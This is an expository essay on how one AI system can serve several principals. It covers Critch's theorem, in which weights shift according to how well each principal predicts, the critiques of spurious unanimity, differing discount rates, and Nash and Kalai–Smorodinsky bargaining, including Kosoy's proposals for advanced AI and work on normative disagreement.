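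Ana's POMDP and Ben's must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that a single policy can run in both. They can differ in everything else, including how the world responds to the robot, what its sensors are likely to show and which outcomes are good. The two owners agree on a policy before the robot starts, and the policy can use everything the robot has seen and done. Each owner judges the policy by their own POMDP, and Pareto optimality depends on those separate judgements. The results extend to any number of principals.

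In Critch's example, adapted here to Ana and Ben, a robot that they own is about to find a cake. It can give the whole cake to either owner or split it in half. Each owner gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that it will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, and Ben's probabilities are the reverse.

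If the robot always splits the cake, each owner gets 20. If it instead gives everything to Ana when the cake looks red and everything to Ben when it looks green, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour with the cake as the stake.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Since the colour affects nobody's utility, the robot faces the same choice whichever colour it sees. Ana gets the whole cake if she has more than two-thirds of the total weight, Ben gets it if she has less than one-third, and in between the robot splits it. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two actions tie, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But then one of the owners never gets more than half the cake, so can't expect more than 20.

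### Why the weights change

Critch's geometric argument for weighted sums still works when beliefs differ, as long as each expectation uses its owner's probabilities. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ that add up to one, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$w_A\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A;\pi] + w_B\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B;\pi].$$

The weighted sum above equals the policy's expected utility in a combined process that begins with a biased coin toss, made before the robot starts and with its result hidden. With probability $w_A$ the world works as Ana believes and only her utility counts, and with probability $w_B$ it works as Ben believes and only his counts. The policies that are Pareto optimal for Ana and Ben are therefore the ones that would be best for a single imaginary principal facing this combined process.

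That reduces the problem to a familiar one. After any history $h$ of actions and observations, the best policy for a single principal takes the action $a$ with the highest expected utility given that history. Here this is

$$P(A\mid h)\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A\mid h,a] + P(B\mid h)\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B\mid h,a],$$

where $P(A\mid h)$ is the probability that the coin picked Ana's world. What the robot sees is evidence about the coin. If Ana's model gave the observations a higher probability than Ben's did, they make it likelier that the coin picked Ana's world. Write $P_A(h)$ for the probability that Ana's model gave to the observations so far, taking the robot's own actions as given. By Bayes' rule, $P(A\mid h)$ is proportional to $w_A P_A(h)$, and likewise for Ben. The robot should therefore choose the action that maximises

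$$w_A\,P_A(h)\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A\mid h,a] + w_B\,P_B(h)\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B\mid h,a].$$

In the main theorem, the robot uses each owner's own beliefs to work out what is good for that owner, and multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has observed. If the two owners have the same beliefs, these probabilities are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

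If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, a red cake makes Ana's weight nine times Ben's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Ben scores 3. If the cake is green, giving it all to Ben scores 27 and giving it all to Ana scores 3. The robot carries out the same bet for any starting weight on Ana between about 0.18 and 0.82.

The calculation looks like ordinary learning, but the coin is fictitious, and correctly predicting a colour isn't evidence that Ana deserves more cake. Critch acknowledges that the device mixes up facts and values in a way many people would call an error. He also speculates that someone who acted like this on behalf of several outlooks might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

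Small differences in accuracy compound the longer the robot runs. Suppose that Ana gives a probability of 60% to what the robot sees each day and Ben gives it 50%. Ana's weight relative to Ben's then grows by a fifth each day, and after thirty days it is about 237 times what it was at the start.

### The frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simulated grid on which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. They gave the grid two goals, one for each principal. Principal 1 believed that every move succeeds, while Principal 2 believed that the ice is slippery and that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

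In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent initially headed for Principal 2's goal, but by the ninth frame, after eight successful moves, it had turned towards Principal 1's goal. Principal 1 had given each success a probability of 1, and Principal 2 had given it 0.8. Since 0.8⁸ is about 0.17, the ratio of the weights had shifted roughly sixfold in Principal 1's favour.

In the second run the ice was slippery, and the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so the weight on that principal's utility fell to zero and the agent went to the other goal. The rule only multiplies the weight, so it can't recover from zero, and a principal can permanently lose all influence over the system when a single event they considered impossible happens.

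A principal who expects nothing more from the system may stop cooperating, so the researchers also tested when the losing principal would notice. At each point in the two runs, they simulated the agent's future 100 times using the losing principal's model. In the first run, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent changed direction at frame 9, then dropped sharply. In the second, Principal 1 could see after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

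These runs illustrate the theorem but give little evidence of whether the method would work in practice. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, reviewers objected that the world had very few states and that the agent could always see where it was, which avoided the harder problem the theory addresses. One reviewer added that the method isn't really reinforcement learning, because the agent calculates its actions from models it already has instead of learning from rewards.

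### What the principals must know, promise and report

The theorem assumes that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, which means that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. They must also have finished learning from each other. If Ana knows that Ben has seen the cake being made, his confidence that it will look green gives her a reason to change her mind rather than bet against him. Critch suggests that in such cases one principal might give up some weight in return for what the other knows, but leaves open how they would make this trade.

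People this open about their beliefs might not be able to keep disagreeing. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities, and have common knowledge of their current ones, must now agree. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Critch replied that people don't start with the same probabilities, because their genes and cultures differ. He also doubted that people who argue ever have full common knowledge of their disagreement, since talking for longer usually uncovers a misunderstanding. This second reply applies to his own theorem as much as to Aumann's. Critch and Russell say it would be enough for the principals to reach a "persistent disagreement" that the AI cannot mediate.

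The principals must also keep to the agreement. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Ben expects to get nothing from the policy he agreed to, and he would do better to switch the robot off and ask for half. Critch and Russell accept that the benefits depend on principals upholding the contract after they lose a bet. Their model leaves out any control the principals have over the running system, although most owners would keep some.

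Finally, the robot needs accurate reports of what each principal believes. The cake example shows that a principal can gain by misreporting, although one of the NIPS reviewers thought the rule would prevent this because principals gain influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Ana says that red and green are equally likely. If the cake looks red, her weight is five times Ben's and she still gets the whole cake. If it looks green, she keeps about 36% of the total weight, enough for the robot to split the cake. By her real beliefs she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Ben expects only 18, less than if they had agreed to share. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems, along with how to choose starting weights that leave each side better off than without a deal.

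### Spurious unanimity

Even if all these assumptions hold, it is unclear whether the robot should act on such an agreement. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while splitting the cake would produce 40. The owners' expectations add up to 54 only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreements spurious. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a small, poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and people that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The other group values the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience without threatening it. An international organisation is ready to build the bridge as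 soon as the people agree. In Mongin's view, their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

He argues that an observer who ranks options on behalf of a group needs reasons for the ranking. The fact that people prefer an option isn't a sufficient reason, so the observer has to look at why they prefer it. If their reasons contradict each other, the observer can't accept them all, and the Pareto principle doesn't determine which to accept. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer would have to decide that on other grounds.

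Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel to the death. Each gets a utility of 1 from winning, 0 from calling it off and −5 from losing. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. Yet if their utilities are comparable, the total will be −4 whoever wins.

They propose applying the Pareto condition only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that if the group also maximises expected utility, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. The two sets of weights are separate, so a robot built this way could start from an average of Ana's and Ben's beliefs and give more credence to whichever of them predicted better, without giving more weight to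 that person's utility. On the frozen lake, it would learn that the ice wasn't slippery without changing its goals.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) respects more of the agreements that people reach. It requires that everyone prefer the choice and that some single belief would justify it for everyone, even if nobody holds that belief. The cake bet fails this test because Ana is better off betting than sharing only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Ben only if it is below one-third.

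This version of the objection depends on a difference between tastes and beliefs. Trade between people with different tastes is usually welcome, because tastes can't be mistaken, but when beliefs are incompatible somebody is probably wrong. Mongin goes further and rejects some agreements between people who know exactly what will happen but like different parts of it. That seems too strong for a system with several principals, since in many ordinary compromises each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants.

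Restricting the condition to shared probabilities also has a weakness, because people can agree on a probability and all be wrong. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Each draws a white ball, assumes that the other's is black, and concludes that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Anyone who hears both opinions can work out that the number is two. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related criticism that the 2004 proposal can bind the group to a unanimous preference that everyone would reverse after pooling their private information.

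### Critch's defence

Critch told Filan that the theorem describes what Pareto optimality requires, and that he thinks many bad outcomes could follow from it. He doesn't claim that an AI ought to settle bets between its principals. His interest in Pareto optimal policies is practical. Each party compares the joint plan with what it could get alone, and if the plan could be better for one side without being worse for the other, that side may walk away needlessly. When the alternative is a conflict over powerful AI, a plan that looks good to everyone at the start is very valuable.

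Critch accepts that such a policy is unfair to people with mistaken beliefs, who may agree to it only because they are mistaken and then lose influence at every step. Filan suggested that people already tolerate institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch, who used to work in finance, answered that not everybody tolerates it, and that the market gives ever more resources to the people and institutions that are best at predicting it. He would like principals to share information before they agree on a policy, so that they have less to bet on.

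Mongin and Critch largely address different questions, since Mongin asks what an impartial observer has reason to do and Critch asks what self-interested parties would sign. But the practical argument depends on how firmly the parties are committed, because a party that loses the bet will leave if it can, and cooperation will then end partway through instead of never starting. The argument also assumes that people want every possible gain. Another NIPS reviewer doubted this, observing that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else.

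An AI system may also know more than the people it serves. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that letting principals bet is then wasteful, and that one could justify applying the system's own probabilities to everyone's utilities. This restores Harsanyi's fixed weights, but principals who distrust the system's probabilities may see little reason to accept this approach.

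### Principals who discount the future differently

Pitis's main result is about patience. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step later is worth 90% of the same reward now. Principals can agree on all the facts and still have different discount factors.

Suppose a robot spends each day either playing with Ben or working for Ana. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. These values come from an example Pitis gives for one agent with two objectives. With equal weights, the plans compare as follows.

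| Plan | Ben | Ana | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But the robot faces the same table each day and makes the same choice, so it plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

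Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose the group meets Harsanyi's original conditions, its preferences about tomorrow will stay the same when tomorrow comes, and its preferences depend only on the present state, not on how that state came about. If $V_i$ is the value of the future to person $i$ from tomorrow onwards, and $\gamma_i$ is that person's discount factor, the future contributes $\sum_i w_i\gamma_i V_i$ to today's weighted sum. Applying the group's own discount factor $\gamma$ to tomorrow's weighted sum gives $\gamma\sum_i w_i V_i$. These are equal for every possible set of values only if everyone with a non-zero weight has the same discount factor.

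The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor, so it only has to store one extra number per person. After a day of play the weights are 0.5 for Ben and 0.9 for Ana. Starting work now scores 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more before starting scores 2.68, so the robot starts work. Critch's theorem leads to the same adjustment, since it places no restriction on how each utility function depends on time.

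The adjustment also steadily shifts influence towards the more patient person, so after ten days Ana's weight is about 357 times Ben's. More generally, the system keeps following the principals' first-day preferences, even if they change their minds or a new generation takes over. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", in which the robot updates the weights as before, then mixes in some of the principals' current starting weights. The share kept from the past, $\eta$, lies between 0 and 1. If $\eta$ is 1, the robot follows the first-day preferences permanently, while if it is 0, the robot uses only the current starting weights each day, which brings back the procrastination.

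In another example, the principals gradually come to prefer playing once every ten days. With $\eta$ at 0.9, the robot plays once, works for 14 days and then settles into the new pattern. This plan is worth 3.105 by the standards of the first day, compared with 3.200 for the plan that ignores the change.

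## Bargaining from an agreed fallback outcome

Critch left open how to choose starting weights that leave each party better off than it would be without an agreement. Bargaining theory makes that requirement part of the objective. The designer specifies a disagreement point, which is what each person gets without an agreement, and the system chooses among outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the disagreement point. The standard solutions don't require comparing one person's utility with another's, but somebody has to decide what would happen without an agreement, and people may dispute that as much as a set of weights.

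### The Nash solution

A bargaining problem consists of the combinations of utilities that a group can reach and a disagreement point $d$, which gives each person $i$ a utility of $d_i$. Any one person can bring about disagreement by refusing to agree, while every other outcome needs everyone's consent. The theory usually assumes that people can agree on lotteries, and that at least one option is better than disagreement for all of them. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the option with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

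$$\max_u \prod_i (u_i - d_i), \qquad \text{with } u_i \ge d_i \text{ for everyone.}$$

Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. In the best trade, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall from 60 to 56.

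The argument for the product is that no other rule meets four conditions. One is Pareto optimality, and Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states the others as follows:

- Symmetry: if swapping the people round leaves the problem unchanged, they all get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of someone's utility scale does not change the outcome.
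- Contraction independence: if some options disappear, but the chosen one and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

Economists often call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, which concerns how a group ranks a pair of options.

The proof for two people starts by choosing utility scales on which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the option with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No available option can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because a lottery giving that option a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a larger symmetric set whose members have sums of at most 2. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality require the choice to be (1, 1). By contraction independence, (1, 1) is still the choice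 when the extra options are removed, and by scale invariance the result also holds on the original scales.

Without the symmetry condition, people can have unequal bargaining power. The weighted Nash solution gives each person's gain its own exponent before multiplying the gains together. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) found that this solution can arise without anyone choosing it when a generative model is retrained on synthetic data curated by two groups with different preferences. If the groups' preferred outputs are far enough apart, the model's long-run mixture of outputs maximises the weighted product. For example, if one group has 30% of the preference weight, its share $a$ of the outputs maximises $a^{0.3}(1-a)^{0.7}$, which gives $a = 0.3$. In simulations, the mixture matched the weighted Nash solution closely at moderate separations and perfectly at the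 largest separation tested.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The Nash solution can make someone worse off when the group's options improve. Suppose that Ana and Ben share a robot whose options are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5) to them, with a disagreement point of (0, 0). The Nash solution is the third option. An update then adds an option worth (10, 7). The product of their gains is 70 under the new option, compared with 56.25 under the old choice, so the robot switches and Ben's value falls from 7.5 to 7.

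Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution that avoids this. It replaces contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which says that new options must not make a person worse off unless they raise the best outcome that somebody else could hope for. Let $a_i$ be the most that person $i$ could get from any option that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The solution maximises the smallest share of a possible gain that anyone receives:

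$$\max_u \min_i \frac{u_i - d_i}{a_i - d_i}.$$

After the update, it chooses the new option with a probability of about 77% and Ben's favourite otherwise. Ana and Ben each expect 7.7, so both benefit.

The two solutions also give different shares when one person is more averse to risk than the other. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two people divide a pie. The first person's utility equals their share, and the second person's equals the square root of theirs, which makes the second person averse to risk. The Nash solution gives the first person two-thirds of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 62%. Kıbrıs notes that under both solutions a person generally does better when the other person is more averse to risk.

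The Nash solution gives the more cautious person a smaller share. That is plausible as a description of how negotiations go, which is what Nash meant to provide. He assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. Later work supports this reading by showing that when two people take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. It is less clear why an AI that arbitrates between its owners should give the cautious one less.

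### The household's bargain

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe would each get 0 without an agreement. If the robot must follow a single routine, the products of their gains are the same as in the original table, and the Nash solution is R, with a product of 144. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also R. The most that Ana, Ben and Chloe could get is 7, 7 and 10 respectively, and R gives them 57%, 86% and 60% of that. The smallest share under R, 57%, is larger than the smallest share under S (50%), Q (43%) or P (zero).

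Lotteries improve on R under both rules. Choosing P with probability 0.35 and Q otherwise gives expected utilities of 4.4, 5.05 and 6.5, whose product is about 144.4. Including R in the lottery raises the product to about 145.2.

| Solution | Choice | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, single routine | R | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Nash, with lotteries | P 14%, Q 35%, R 51% | 4.08 | 5.44 | 6.53 |
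| Kalai–Smorodinsky, with lotteries | P 36%, Q 64% | 4.45 | 5.09 | 6.36 |

The lottery between P and Q in the last row gives Ana and Chloe 64% of their best outcomes and Ben 73%. Choosing S with probability 8/11 and Q otherwise would also give Ana and Chloe 64%, but would give Ben only 68%. Both lotteries have the same smallest share, so the formula alone doesn't rule out the second, which is needlessly worse for Ben. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) modifies the solution for groups of any size. When the smallest shares are equal, Imai's version compares the next smallest, and so on, so here it selects the lottery between P and Q.

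Both solutions violate the assumption of group rationality in Harsanyi's theorem. The lottery between P and Q has a higher product than either routine alone, but a group that follows expected utility theory never prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) likewise found that neither solution is consistent with its rationality condition. Diamond, who wanted a fair coin toss to have some value, might welcome this. But if the draw selects P, a robot that recalculates will choose to draw again, so it has to be built to accept the result.

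### Threats, payments and other ways to change the bargain

A disagreement point of zero for everyone implies that Chloe would be as badly off without a deal as with loud work all day. If the robot instead stays switched off until the owners agree, Chloe gets a quiet house, which might be worth 5 to her. With (0, 0, 5) as the disagreement point, the product of the owners' gains is 60 for Q and 24 for R. S gives Chloe no gain, and P would leave her worse off than no deal. If the robot must follow a single routine, Q is now both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

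This gives Ben a reason to make threats. He could announce that he will run the hedge trimmer all day himself if there is no deal, even though he would gain nothing from it. If the others believe him, Chloe's fallback drops to 0, R wins again, and Ben gets 6 instead of 4. Nash excluded such cases by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor considers bargains in which each player chooses a fallback strategy and the two strategies, played against each other, determine the disagreement point. Diffractor suggests some kinder ways to set that point, but presents them as partial answers to an open question.

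The set of options can also be wrong, for example because it leaves out payments. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob bargain over some tokens, and both solutions divide the tokens between them. Yet both could do better if Bob took all the tokens and Alice received money. Nash's paper considered such payments. When money measures utility well enough for both parties, they choose the trade with the highest total profit and use a payment to split that profit equally. Bargaining then selects the same trade as an unweighted sum, and the two approaches differ only in who pays whom.

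A system that learns more about what people want can also find better bargains. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a version of this for two people who start with opposed preferences over how to divide something. At first each gets half. If the thing turns out to have two aspects, and each person cares about only one of them, both can have everything they want. When the two people put different weights on the aspects, a bargain that takes both aspects into account is better for both in expectation, and the gain grows as their preferences become more complementary.

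### Kosoy's proposal for advanced AI

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested using bargaining to decide what an extremely capable AI should do for everyone alive. In a 2021 online discussion with Wei Dai, she proposed that all users of the AI bargain, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. She considers this natural assuming that a misaligned AI will kill everyone if nobody builds an aligned one. The bargain then guarantees each user an outcome no worse than death.

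Kosoy expected a good bargain to do much better than this. At a minimum, she thought, the AI could build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. Most people care little about what happens far away, so this would be close to ideal by their own standards. Dai replied that it might be hardly better than extinction for a utilitarian, who would compare it with the best possible use of the universe's resources. Kosoy answered that almost nobody is a utilitarian. She wanted an outcome that the vast majority of people would accept and that nobody would start a war or an AI race to improve on.

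However, Kosoy worried that if millions of people want something unpleasant to happen to one infamous person, Nash bargaining might leave that person with a life only somewhat better than death. She thought that Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining would protect such people better, unless some users could gain enormously more than others, because it maximises a minimum.

An example with milder preferences shows the problem. Bob would like to follow some practice in private, and ten other people dislike the thought of it. Each of the ten gets a utility of 10 if Bob abstains and 7 if he doesn't, while Bob gets 10 if he abstains and 14 if he doesn't. The fallback outcome, everyone's death, is worth 0 to all of them. The product of utilities is $10^{11}$, or 100 billion, without the practice and $14 \times 7^{10}$, or about 4 billion, with it, so Nash bargaining forbids the practice and rejects every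 lottery that would sometimes allow it. Each additional objector adds another factor to the product, which tilts it further against the practice. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lets Bob follow the practice with a probability of about 49%, however many objectors there are.

### Ignoring preferences about other people's lives

Kosoy's improved proposal protects Bob by bargaining in two stages. In the first, the AI disregards what she calls nosy preferences, which are preferences about other users' experiences. Let $x_i$ be everything user $i$ experiences, $x_{-i}$ everything the other users experience, and $y$ anything else that matters to somebody but that nobody can observe directly. The "denosing" operator $D_i$ changes user $i$'s utility function $u$ to

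$$(D_i u)(x_i, x_{-i}, y) = \max_{x'} u(x_i, x', y),$$

where $x'$ can be any combination of experiences for the other users. The new function evaluates each outcome as if the other users' experiences were already ideal for user $i$, while leaving user $i$'s own experiences and $y$ as they are.

In the first stage, the users bargain with these altered utility functions and with death as the disagreement point. The AI then calculates how much each user would value the resulting outcome under their original utility function. Those values become the disagreement point for the second stage, in which the users bargain with their original utility functions, including their nosy preferences.

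In the example, the ten objectors care about Bob's experiences and not their own, so the first stage gives each of them a utility of 10 whether or not Bob follows the practice. Bob still gets 14 if he follows it and 10 if he doesn't, so the first bargain allows it. Under the original utility functions, this outcome gives each objector 7 and Bob 14, and it becomes the disagreement point for the second stage. Forbidding the practice would then lower Bob's utility from 14 to 10, so he can refuse.

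The objectors can still offer Bob something in return. Suppose each of them could give up one point to provide something else Bob wants, raising his utility without the practice to 15. Each objector would then have 9 instead of 7, and Bob would have 15 instead of 14, so everyone prefers the exchange. Kosoy expects many such trades. If two people's utopias each contain something that the other finds repugnant and that neither cares much about keeping, the bargain will remove both.

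### Objections and Kosoy's replies

The two-stage version was partly an answer to a question about punishment. Kosoy had said that the AI would prevent users from simulating other living people without their consent. A participant asked why bargaining would produce that rule if a large group wanted to simulate and punish a person X, and only X and a few others objected. The first stage deals with this by ignoring what the group wants to happen to X. The first stage doesn't protect characters that the AI creates for somebody's private world, because they are not users. Kosoy accepts that some people might create characters merely to dominate them, and calls this bad but far better than extinction.

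Another commenter pointed out that one user's experience might contain a copy of another user. Suppose someone wants to experience an enemy's suffering in enough detail to require a simulation of that enemy. The operator leaves a user's own experiences alone, so the first bargain might permit the simulation, and the enemy could not undo it in the second. If the AI treated the copy as a user instead, someone who wanted to watch Hitler suffer might have to watch Hitler's fantasies come true. Kosoy hoped that a more rigorous version, based on her theory of how an agent can reason about its place in the physical world, would place other users' minds out of scope. Almost any experience could then satisfy a wish to see someone suffer, since anything could count as a simulation of that person under the operator. The commenter doubted that this would work for somebody who insists on strong evidence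 that the victim is real. Kosoy acknowledged that the theory had larger unsolved problems.

Extreme preferences can also leave nothing to bargain over. If one user prefers everyone's death to every alternative, everyone's death is the only outcome that all users find at least as good as the disagreement point. Kosoy first suggested filtering out such people. The commenter saw no principled way to decide whom to remove, and expected unusual moral views to be common among highly intelligent people because they can reason their way to such views. As a milder measure, Kosoy proposed an amplified operator that also treats $y$ as ideal for that user. The AI couldn't apply it to everyone, since nobody's preferences would then determine $y$. The commenter worried that it might silence altruists who fear a future full of suffering. Kosoy was willing to apply it to people who would truly choose extinction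 to prevent suffering, and thought there were few of them.

In this proposal, only people alive when the AI is launched are users. Kosoy limits it to them because the AI can only identify and learn about people who exist, and because its builders need only living people's support. Users who care about future generations can bargain on their behalf. The commenter imagined that 90% of users want to include future people in later rounds of bargaining, while 10% agree only if their own power never shrinks. Over many rounds, the people who refuse to share power could end up with nearly all of it. Kosoy replied that there is only one round, in which the 10% would keep roughly 10% of the power, and that this is acceptable in exchange for their cooperation. The commenter concluded that the problem was probably not serious, since users in the first round could adopt any better procedure that somebody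 designed.

The most damaging objection is that users can gain by misleading the AI about what they want. Kosoy proposed giving each user an "AI lawyer" that makes the best possible case for them, so that nobody benefits from being a better negotiator. Dai pointed out that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie as their clients. In the household, Chloe's lawyer might claim that every routine except Q is worse for her than no agreement. If the others accept this, she gets 10. But Ana's lawyer might claim that Q is worse for Ana than no agreement, and then no routine is acceptable to everyone. Each lawyer would exaggerate until the benefit of a better bargain no longer outweighed the added risk of no agreement, so that risk could not be zero. With Kosoy's disagreement point, this is a risk of killing everybody. If the real consequence of failure were milder, the lawyers would lie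 more.

Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a satisfactory solution. She listed other possibilities, such as using reliable lie detectors, inspecting uploaded minds, and learning only from behaviour that predates the AI. General theorems on misreporting suggest that a bargaining rule alone won't solve the problem.

She also mentioned a different disagreement point, in which the AI serves one randomly chosen user. Nobody can then block a bargain just by preferring extinction, but the users may have little left to agree on. In the household, this fallback is random dictatorship, which gives Chloe only 3.3. No lottery over the four routines makes one owner better off than this without making another worse off, so bargaining would leave the owners with the fallback.

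### A fallback calculated from smaller groups

In a separate short post, Kosoy proposed a way to calculate the disagreement point instead of choosing it. She had rejected two simple candidates. One gives each person the best result they could secure if everyone else tried to harm them, which she considered an unhealthy starting point. The other is a world without people, which a single psychopath might prefer to any alternative.

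The new proposal defines the best outcome for a group recursively, starting with one person, for whom it is whatever that person most wants. For a larger group, the AI first works out the best outcome for every subgroup with one fewer member, assuming the missing person doesn't exist. Each person's disagreement utility is the lowest they would get in any of those outcomes, including the one for the subgroup without them. The full group then uses Nash bargaining, with these utilities as the disagreement point.

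In a two-person example, a selfish person gets 1 from existing and 0 otherwise, while a psychopath gets −1 if the selfish person exists and 0 otherwise. The selfish person's disagreement utility is 0, because the psychopath would choose an empty world. The psychopath's is −1, because the selfish person would choose to exist. If the selfish person exists with probability $p$, the product of their gains is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. With $n$ selfish people and one psychopath, each selfish person exists with probability $n/(n+1)$, or about 91% when there are ten. A single extreme user can therefore make the outcome worse but can't veto it. If the ten people are instead altruists who want as many of their group as possible to exist, almost all of them do.

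Kosoy believes that this method gives people no incentive to make threats, because the disagreement point never depends on what they would do to harm one another. A commenter objected that it treats making people disappear as an acceptable outcome. Kosoy replied that this happens only if enough people want it strongly enough, but agreed that it might be better to give nosy preferences less weight. An alternative to imagining a person away is to imagine the AI ignoring that person's preferences, but someone whom others hate might then have a disagreement point worse than death.

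### Disagreement about the rule itself

People who accept the same disagreement point may still prefer different bargaining solutions. When the robot can randomise, Ana expects 4.45 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 4.08 under Nash, while Ben and Chloe both do better under Nash. They could bargain over which solution to use, but they would need a rule for that bargain too.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when nobody settles this in advance. They imagined companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them. The systems are all cooperative, but they may be trained to optimise different social welfare functions. In symmetric situations, all impartial functions lead to the same outcome. In asymmetric ones, maximising the sum of the parties' payoffs may lead to one agreement, maximising the smallest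 payoff to another, and maximising the product to a coin toss between them. They call this normative disagreement. Some proposals are still unreasonable by any impartial standard. If one agreement gives two parties 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function ranks the second higher.

The idea has been tested in two simulated games. In the first, two agents repeatedly choose between two options and get nothing unless they choose the same one, but each agent prefers a different option. In the second, agents collect coins on a grid, and the arrangement with the highest total reward benefits one of them more. The agents were variants of a tit-for-tat algorithm, which cooperates but punishes a partner that stops cooperating, and of another learning method. Separately trained agents did only slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair if they optimised the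 same welfare function, but much worse if their functions differed. In the coin game, some agents wrongly treated a partner's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. An agent that noticed its partner following a different function drew a new one from its own set, and punished the partner only for real defection. Cooperation failed only when the two sets had no function in common. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts both the sum and a function that penalises inequality will end up using the second if its partner refuses everything else. Companies would therefore have a reason to build stubborn negotiators, which fail to cooperate when they meet each other.

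A single AI system that serves several people avoids this failure because its developer can give it one rule. Those people still have to accept the rule, and they can usually work out whom it favours.

### Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining in machine learning

Bargaining solutions are easier to apply when the system can measure each party's utility directly. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) apply one to training a single prediction model for several groups of people, such as loan applicants with long and short credit histories. Each group is a bargaining party, and its utility rises with the accuracy of the model's predictions for it. The disagreement point is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. The method measures each group's improvement over this baseline as a share of the largest improvement possible for that group. It then chooses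 the model that makes the smallest of these shares as large as possible, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

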